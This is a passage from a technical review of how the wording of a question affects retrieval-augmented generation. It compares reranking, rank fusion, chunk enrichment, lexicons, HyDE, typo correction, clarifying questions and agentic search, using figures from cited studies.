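If the whole collection fits in the prompt, the system can skip retrieval, so the wording of a question can't cause it to miss a relevant document. Banerjee and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the models every article needed for a question plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all. GPT-5 answered 82% of the questions correctly, Gemini 80% and Sonnet 68%, well above their scores with ten retrieved chunks. But this comparison favours the long prompt because it always contained the right articles, while the retriever had to find them among 609.

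Their fairer test used the same 11 scientific papers for both methods. The long prompt still scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher on the judge's scale with all five models, although only 38 of the questions had answers. Part of its advantage arose because the questions identified a paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Most chunks contain neither, while the long prompt kept each paper's title and structure.

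A long prompt doesn't fully solve the vocabulary problem, because the generator still has to connect the user's words with the document's. The question about the vegan character is modeled on the NoLiMa benchmark, which deliberately avoids shared words between the question and the text. Repantis and colleagues note that models' performance on NoLiMa drops as the text gets longer.

Size is the other obstacle. The 609 news articles come to 1.2 million tokens, and the ship's manuals are probably longer. If each of 100 manuals had 200 entries of 400 characters, they would come to about 2 million tokens, which would be slow and expensive to process for every question. But one manual would be only about 21,000 tokens. If the system could identify the manual a question concerns, it could give the generator the whole manual, and loose wording could no longer keep the right entry from reaching the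 generator. Banerjee and colleagues don't conclude that long prompts should replace retrieval in general.

### What can a reranker recover?

A dense retriever computes a chunk's vector before the user asks anything. A reranker processes the question and the chunk together, so it can compare "the thing that measures the shaking" directly with "vibration values". It has to run separately on every question-chunk pair, so systems use it only on a short list of candidates from the retriever, such as the top 25, and pass the best few to the generator.

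A reranker can't restore a chunk that the retriever left off the candidate list. If it sorts 30 candidates and the generator receives the top four, it can move a correct chunk from 12th place to first, but it can't recover one that the retriever ranked 45th. Recall@4 after reranking therefore can't exceed Recall@30 before it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls the loss of evidence below a cutoff "rank truncation", and a reranker only moves that cutoff further down.

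Better reranking could still raise recall a lot. On informal PopQA questions, ModernBERT's Recall@5 was 0.640 and its Recall@100 was 0.849. A perfect reranker with 100 candidates could therefore have raised Recall@5 to 0.849, well above the 0.741 that the original questions reached without reranking.

The reranker that Cao and colleagues tested did less than that but still helped. On reworded questions, it raised recall by an average of 16.56% and answer scores by 8.50%. On the original questions, the gains were 7.40% and 1.83%. The estimates below combine these gains with the average losses on PopQA for ModernBERT and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator. They assume that each gain is a percentage of the score before reranking.

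| Questions | Recall | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no reranker | 100 | 100 |
| Reworded, no reranker | 81 | 80 |
| Reworded, with reranker | 95 | 87 |
| Original, with reranker | 107 | 102 |

On these figures, reranking recovered about 70% of the recall lost to rewording but only a third of the correct answers lost. One likely reason is that the generator still received the inaccurate question. It had also answered some questions correctly without the right passage, so retrieving that passage could not add a correct answer. Reranking helped the original questions too, so people who used the documents' terms still got better results than those who didn't.

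Reranking helps most when the first search is weak. Cuconasu and colleagues reranked the top 25 passages and gave the generator the best five in ranked order. With BM25, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 59.3%, but with the dense retriever BGE it rose only from 68.0% to 68.5%. (With the five passages in reverse order, BGE's gain was 2.3 points.)

To help, a reranker also has to use information that the retriever didn't. Muthyam's reranker compared embeddings much as the original search had, and it changed almost nothing.

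### Can two retrievers cover for each other?

BM25 and a dense retriever often fail on different questions, as they did in the farming study, so a developer can run both and combine their lists. Their scores are on different scales, which makes adding them directly a poor idea. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only the ranks. A chunk's fused score is the sum, over the two lists, of

1 / (60 + rank)

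The constant 60 is a common default that reduces the advantage of the very top ranks. Here is an invented example:

| Chunk | BM25 rank | Dense rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, loose cable (right chunk) | 2 | 6 | 1/62 + 1/66 = 0.0313 |
| Dead start button | 1 | 30 | 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275 |
| Pump vibrates too much | 40 | 1 | 1/100 + 1/61 = 0.0264 |

The right chunk comes first because both retrievers ranked it fairly high, although neither ranked it first. But fusion can also lower the right chunk's rank. Suppose the user's wording shares so little with the right chunk that BM25 ranks it 200th, while the dense retriever ranks it third. Its fused score is 1/260 + 1/63, or 0.0197. A wrong chunk that ranks 20th in both lists scores 0.0250 and overtakes it. Everyday wording can easily cause this when the documents use technical terms, because the mismatch hurts BM25 badly.

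*Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) reports a case where fusion hurt retrieval on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers. The study measured the share of the relevant paragraphs that fit in the first 512 tokens of retrieved text. The dense retriever nomic scored 47.8 alone, about five points more than when fused with BM25. On a second set, of programmers' questions about software documentation, nomic alone did not beat the fused system. Developers who combine retrievers should therefore compare the result with the dense retriever alone, preferably on both everyday and technical questions. They can also give the better retriever more weight.

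### Changing the retriever or the chunks

Another approach is to train the retriever to give similar vectors to different wordings of the same question. This adds no computation when a user asks a question, but the developer has to recompute every chunk's vector with the new model. Zhuang and Zuccon used this approach, together with a model that reads individual characters, to reduce the loss from a single typing error to 19%. Typing errors are easy to generate automatically, but to teach a retriever everyday words for technical equipment, a developer has to know or guess which words people use.

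Varied training data may also explain why rewording lowered ModernBERT's recall less than Contriever's, by 13.3% on average compared with 16.7%, as Cao and colleagues suggest. They add that learning to fill in hidden words during training could help ModernBERT cope with damaged text, but this can't explain the difference because BERT, the model underlying Contriever, learned the same way. The two retrievers also differ in several other ways, and ModernBERT did slightly worse than Contriever on translated questions. Training the same model with and without the varied questions would be a better test.

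Developers can also add likely search terms to the chunks without changing the retriever. Mangla had a language model write a title, a summary, keywords and two or three questions that the chunk answers for each chunk. The retriever searched this extra text along with the original. For the accelerometer entry, the model might add "Why is the vibration sensor not showing anything?", which would let BM25 match the word "sensor".

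The Qasper questions suit this test because their writers had seen only each paper's title and abstract, so the questions often use different words from the paragraph that contains the answer. The table shows how much the added text improved retrieval on 951 questions. The baseline used the same chunks with only their section headings added, which takes no extra work.

| Retriever | Gain, in percentage points |
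|---|---|
| BM25 | 8.7 |
| BM25 fused with nomic | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 embedding model | 1.5 |
| BM25 fused with nomic, then reranked | 0.4 |

The last two gains are small enough to be due to chance. The embedding model could presumably already match many of the differing words, so the added text helped little. With BM25, the gain was 24.4 points for the fifth of the questions where the new text supplied a question word missing from the chunk. It was only 3.2 points when the question contained words missing from the chunk and the new text didn't supply them.

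Mangla published the hypotheses and measures before building any index, which makes selective reporting less likely. But each search covered a single paper, with an average of 24 chunks. In a large collection, the added terms could make many wrong chunks match, as "sensor" did in the BM25 example. Better retrieval with the fused retriever raised the answers' F1 by only 1.4 points, although the generator was small.

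Changing the retriever helped about twice as much as adding text. The Qwen3 model with only section headings scored about 11 points higher than the fused retriever without the added text, and 5.5 points higher than the fused retriever with it. Mangla recommends upgrading the embedding model first, or adding a reranker if recomputing all the vectors isn't practical. With the fused retriever, splitting papers at their headings also scored 7.5 points higher than splitting them every 512 characters, although on the software documentation overlapping windows of 256 tokens did better than headings.

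Adding text to documents should help most when a system relies on BM25 and its users don't know the official terms. In Sapru's collection of benefit rules, for example, a single added keyword would let BM25 match a search for "food stamps". For less familiar expressions, the model that writes the keywords has to predict other people's wording, just as the original author did.

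## How much is recovered by rewriting the question or searching again?

A system can try to repair a poorly worded question by adding the documents' terms, correcting the spelling, asking the user for a missing detail, or reading the first results and searching again. Most of these methods don't change the index, so a developer can add them to an existing system without recomputing any vectors. But a bad rewrite can worsen the results for a question that worked before.

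### Adding terms from a word list

Sapru tested one of the simplest repairs on the everyday questions about public benefits. The software looks up everyday expressions in a hand-written lexicon and adds the matching official terms to the question before the BM25 search. For example, it adds "supplemental nutrition assistance program" for "food stamps", "child care and development fund" for "daycare", and "low income home energy assistance" for "heat shut off".

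| Questions | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wording | 16% | 44% | 0.30 |
| Everyday wording with lexicon | 64% | 80% | 0.72 |
| Official wording | 84% | 100% | 0.91 |

The lexicon turned nine more of the 25 questions into hits, recovering 64% of the loss in Recall@5. Sapru treats this as an upper bound because the same process produced the lexicon and the questions. Someone who types "help with my gas bill" gains nothing from an entry for "heat shut off". A fairer test would have one group write the lexicon and another write the questions.

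A lexicon can also add the wrong term. In the invented BM25 example with 1,000 chunks, it might add "accelerometer" whenever a user types "sensor". The four chunks that mention accelerometers would then score at least 5.40 each, and chunks that mention only sensors would score 2.81, so the right chunk must be in the top four. But another operator may ask about a "temperature sensor". If "temperature" occurs in 100 chunks, a chunk with both words scores 5.11, and the four accelerometer chunks rank above it and take the top four places. Adding "accelerometer" only for a more specific phrase, such as "measures shaking", avoids this problem but matches fewer questions.

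Sapru prefers a lexicon to automatic rewriting because people can check it. If "food stamps" leads to the wrong programme, a legal-aid lawyer can find the entry and fix it. The lexicon's maintainers still have to know what users say, and Sapru warns that careless maintenance could leave out the expressions of a particular region or group.

A glossary works in the other direction, explaining technical terms that the user already knows. *Telco-oRAG* (Bornea, Ayed and colleagues, 2025) uses one for questions about mobile network standards, such as "What role does PCRF play in QoS control?" The abbreviations provide an embedding model with little information. A language model first rephrases the question. The software then looks up the abbreviations and technical terms in the standards' official vocabulary and adds their full names and definitions to the question before searching.

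On 500 multiple-choice questions about telecom terms, GPT-3.5 answered 80.2% correctly without documents, 84.8% with ordinary RAG and 90.8% with the full system. The full system got 30 more questions right than ordinary RAG, but this may be mainly because it also puts the definitions in the final prompt, where they may directly answer a question about what a term means, rather than because it retrieves better documents.

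A glossary also does little for someone who writes "the thing that measures the shaking". The question contains no technical term to look up, so that person needs a lexicon instead.

*An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (Bourdin, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) advises small industrial companies to find out which component fails on an unfamiliar term before choosing a repair. For the embedding model, the paper suggests a synonym dictionary or combining dense retrieval with word matching; for the generator, it suggests putting a vocabulary list in the prompt. Adding the list only to the prompt would not fix a search that misses the right chunk.

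### Searching with an imagined passage

HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings) has a language model guess the documents' wording. The model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the dense retriever searches with that passage's vector instead of the question's. For the operator whose "thing that measures the shaking" shows nothing, the model might write, "If the vibration sensor gives no reading, check its power supply and wiring." This advice may be wrong for the ship, but the passage only has to be closer to the accelerometer entry than the operator's question was.

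Cao and colleagues added HyDE to their ModernBERT system and tested it on PopQA. Recall@5 rose by an average of 2.61% on questions that were less readable, less formal, more polite or misspelt, but fell by 11% on questions translated into Afrikaans and back, and by 5.43% on the original questions. Answer scores rose by 3.77% on reworded questions but fell by 1.92% on the originals.

These changes make the system less sensitive to wording, but partly by lowering recall on the original questions. If informal questions gained the average 2.61%, their recall would rise from 0.640 to about 0.657, while recall on the originals would fall from 0.741 to about 0.701. The gap would shrink by more than half, but about 70% of that reduction would come from the drop on the originals. HyDE also needs an extra model call for every question, and reranking raised recall on reworded questions by much more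 than HyDE did.

Results probably got worse for the original questions because they already contained the right names, and the model added guesses about obscure people and books. Wrong guesses can move the vector toward the wrong passages. Translation sometimes garbled names, such as HMS Blankney, and this could lead the model to write about something else.

HyDE also performs poorly when the right document describes a different event from the one in the question. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, studied 159 software security flaws, each with a disclosure that describes the flaw and a later release note that announces the version fixing it. Someone who asks whether the flaw is still open needs the release note, but the question sounds more like the disclosure. None of the release notes contains the flaw's official identifier. The 2,318 documents in the collection also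 included 2,000 artificial disclosures as distractors.

The table shows how often the right release note was in the top five. One set of questions named the product and the identifier, and the other described the flaw without the identifier.

| Method | With identifier | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 64.1% | 13.8% |
| Dense retriever (MiniLM) | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| HyDE with MiniLM | 15.1% | 15.1% |
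| Lookup through linked records | 100% | 97.5% |

HyDE failed with both kinds of question. When the question included the identifier, the model copied it into all 159 release notes it generated, which made them resemble disclosures. When the question only described the flaw, the model reused the description's vocabulary because it could not predict how a particular software maker would word its release notes. For these questions, searching with the generated note worked much worse than searching with the question itself, although both searches used the same embedding model.

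The lookup succeeded because it fetched the release note by identifier instead of matching its wording. For questions without an identifier, BM25 first searched for the disclosure, which uses much the same words as the question, and ranked it in the top five 97.5% of the time. The software then used the identifier stored with the disclosure to fetch the matching release note. The same method could work for a ship's manual if a symptom and its remedy were in separate chunks that shared a code. Somebody has to create those links, but they work for any wording that finds the symptom.

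The lookup also reduced errors in the answers. Every flaw asked about had a patch, but GPT-4o-mini said there was none for 39% of the questions with ordinary dense retrieval and 16% with the lookup.

### Correcting typing errors

A misspelt question seems easier to repair than a vague one, because it has a correct version to restore. To test this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, added spelling mistakes, slips to neighbouring keys and confusions between similar-looking letters to 20% or 40% of the questions in six standard question sets. The scores below are F1 out of 100, averaged over the six sets and two generators, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

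| Questions with errors | Ordinary RAG | With the proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.84 | 42.33 |
| 20% | 38.04 | 40.16 |
| 40% | 34.39 | 37.52 |

These averages mix damaged and undamaged questions, so they understate the harm the errors did. Ordinary RAG lost 3.80 points when a fifth of the questions had errors. If the other questions kept their scores, the damaged ones lost about 19 points on average, or nearly half of the original score. The 40% row gives almost the same figure. With the correction, the loss was 11 or 12 points per damaged question, so the correction prevented roughly 40% of the loss.

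The system first searches with the misspelt question, using a retriever that the researchers trained to find the right documents despite errors. A language model, also specially trained, then uses the retrieved documents to correct the question. The documents help because they may contain the correct spelling of a name that the model doesn't know. The system then searches again with the corrected question and answers it.

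Asking an ordinary model to correct the question without documents gave worse results than leaving the question unchanged. F1 fell from 41.84 to 27.93 when none of the questions had errors, and from 38.04 to 26.89 when 20% had errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that language models tend to overcorrect, replacing unusual wording with something more common. This is a serious risk for technical manuals, where a rare part name may look like a mistake. Current models are probably more careful, but a developer should still check what a corrector does to accurate questions.

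HyDE did even worse in these tests, with an F1 of 12.83 on error-free questions. Cao and colleagues found much smaller losses, so something besides poor retrieval probably lowered this score, making it weak evidence about HyDE in general.

Zhang and colleagues also tried separate wordings for the search and the prompt, which helps show whether inaccurate wording harms retrieval, generation or both. Using the correct question in only the search or only the prompt improved the answers, and using it in both worked best. A system that corrects a question should therefore pass the corrected version to the generator too, perhaps along with the original in case the correction is wrong.

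A spelling corrector doesn't solve the wider vocabulary problem, since "shaking" is already spelt correctly.

### Asking the user

Rewriting a question can't reliably supply a detail that the user left out. Bacellar's lookup missed only four release notes, and the questions for three of them were too generic to identify the software, such as "Has the issue with improper validation been fixed?" In such cases, the system should ask which program the user means.

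Two of Bacellar's other tests suggest how much such a detail could help. In an artificial collection of court rulings, the first search found the right ruling for 31.2% of 250 questions. Adding the surnames of the parties raised this to 100%, because the surnames identified each ruling. In a collection of artificial security flaws, adding the product's name raised the final success rate from 86% to only 90%, because several flaws affected the same product. A clarifying question is therefore most useful when it asks for a detail that distinguishes the likely answers.

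Bacellar added these details automatically, but real users may not know them. The operator with the blank readings can probably say which pump is affected and copy an error code from the console, but may not know what an accelerometer is. Naming the document helped in the ship study, so asking users which equipment is involved would be a sensible start.

A system could also ask the user to choose between options based on the chunks it has found, such as "Is the vibration reading missing or too high?" This works if the right chunk is among them. If the first search found only chunks about pumps that vibrate too much, every option may be wrong, and the user may pick the closest one. Adding a "none of these" option would help. Each question also delays the answer, so it makes sense to ask only when the chunks lead to different answers.

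### Letting the model decide when to search

Adaptive RAG searches only when the model appears to need documents, and it can search more than once. Some systems monitor the probabilities of the model's next words and start a search when the model seems uncertain. In others, the model writes its own search queries while it reasons. The user's wording can therefore affect whether the system searches, as well as what it searches for.

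In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on six question sets. They used software and a language model to rewrite 500 questions from each set in six ways, and 12 people rewrote 600 of the questions, producing two versions of each. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for up to 55% of questions, at least one of the two human rewrites changed the decision about whether to search. The rate for a single rewrite is lower.

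Randomness in the model's word choice doesn't explain these changes. On one question set, 44.6% of the decisions still changed at a temperature of zero, which makes the model's output nearly deterministic.

Many of the changes in the decision to search may be harmless, because a model can skip a search for a fact it knows or run a search it didn't need. Skipping a search it does need is dangerous. This error was most common for misspelt questions, at a rate of up to 9.4%, so unstable search decisions are only part of the problem.

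The answers did get worse, however. Jang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that wrote its own searches, on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that combine several facts. With BM25, spelling errors lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6%. These are the results with the dense retriever Contriever:

| Questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 59.2% |
| Rewritten as a statement | 59.0% |
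| Less readable | 57.2% |
| Less formal | 55.2% |
| With spelling errors | 45.8% |
| Rewritten by people | 43.4% |

Changes in style did much less damage than misspellings, but some of the misspellings were extreme. For example, "Who is the child of the director of film" became "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme", which a person might also struggle to understand. The human rewrites covered fewer questions than the others, so their larger loss isn't directly comparable. Researchers in language technology or related fields wrote these rewrites after seeing the answers, and ordinary users might write less precise questions.

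Searching several times didn't undo the damage because later searches could drift away from the subject. One question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The first two searches were almost the same for the original question and a human rewrite, and both found relevant documents. By the fourth search, the model working from the rewrite was looking for the "korean movie director" of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, an Ethiopian film, and no longer found anything relevant.

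According to Jang and colleagues, short, unusual rewrites lead to different searches, which then miss the right documents and produce worse answers. The correlations behind this account are mostly weak. Similarity to the original searches correlated at −0.35 with the rate of failed searches, which correlated at only −0.20 with the performance measure. A search can also differ from the original and still be good. The account is plausible, but the change in searches probably explains only part of the decline in answer quality.

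The main models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the smaller one has only 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might detect that it had started searching for the wrong film.

### Can a stronger model recover from a bad first search?

Repeated search can solve the vocabulary problem because the first results can supply the documents' terms for the next search. The operator's question about shaking might first retrieve chunks about pumps that vibrate too much. These chunks don't contain the remedy, but they may contain the words "vibration values" and "accelerometer". If the model detects that the chunks don't match the question, it can then search for "accelerometer vibration values missing". But it may instead accept one of the first procedures and stop searching.

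In Bornea and colleagues' telecom system, GPT-3.5 reads the first search results and writes several possible answers, which the system adds to the question before searching again. On 2,000 questions, the second search raised answer accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the embedding model and chunk size. The gains were larger with the older embedding model, whose first search left more room for improvement.

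Stronger models can run many more searches and change what they look for between them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Each question gives several clues to an obscure answer. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

| Model | Correct, BM25 | Correct, Qwen3 dense retriever | Average searches, BM25 | Average searches, Qwen3 |
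|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |

GPT-5 did better with BM25 than GPT-4.1 did with the dense retriever, so a strong model can make up for a lot of poor retrieval. Some of GPT-5's lead may come from better reasoning about the documents it found, or from what it already knew. Still, replacing BM25 with the dense retriever eliminated about a third of GPT-5's errors and slightly reduced the number of searches. It also more than doubled the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

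These questions are hard to research, but they aren't loosely worded versions of easier ones. The results show that strong models can recover from unsuccessful searches, which should also help when the user's terms are wrong. They don't show how much of the loss from inaccurate wording these models would recover. To measure that, researchers would have to give a current model accurate and inaccurate wordings of the same questions, as Jang and colleagues did with older models.

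A model may also stop searching too early because it is overconfident in a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence and measured calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With BM25, calibration error was 69% for GPT-4.1, which was usually wrong but very confident, and 13.5% for GPT-5. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain why models stop searching, though, since Claude Opus 4 had a calibration error of only 22% and still stopped after about 11 searches.

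Newer models do better, and some may not need a conventional retriever. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus. The model answered 69.0% of the questions correctly with the Qwen3 retriever and 80.0% when it searched the raw text with ordinary command-line tools, which also reduced the total cost from $1,440 to $1,016. A year earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.8% with the same retriever in tests by Chen and colleagues, although the two studies may have set up their systems differently.

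One of these tools, grep, lists the lines of a file that contain a given word or pattern. It matches words as literally as BM25 does, but the model can compensate for loose wording by trying synonyms in turn, such as "vibration", "accelerometer" and "sensor". It can also combine words, read the text around each match and see more than a fixed number of top results.

Li and colleagues found that direct search often did better even when the ordinary system had already found some or all of the right documents, so the 11-point gain did not come entirely from finding documents the retriever had missed. The largest gains came from searching within the documents already found and checking details. However, direct search has to read through the text itself, and the researchers note that conventional retrievers still work well for large collections that rarely change.

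Small models are much worse at this kind of search. *CAFE* (2026), a method for training models to search, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's exact-match score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to only 7.7%. Exact match is a strict measure, but that can't explain most of the difference from 80%. Companies like Fincantieri may have to run a small model themselves to keep their documents private. If they do, a lexicon or a menu for choosing the equipment is probably a safer fix than relying on the model to search again.
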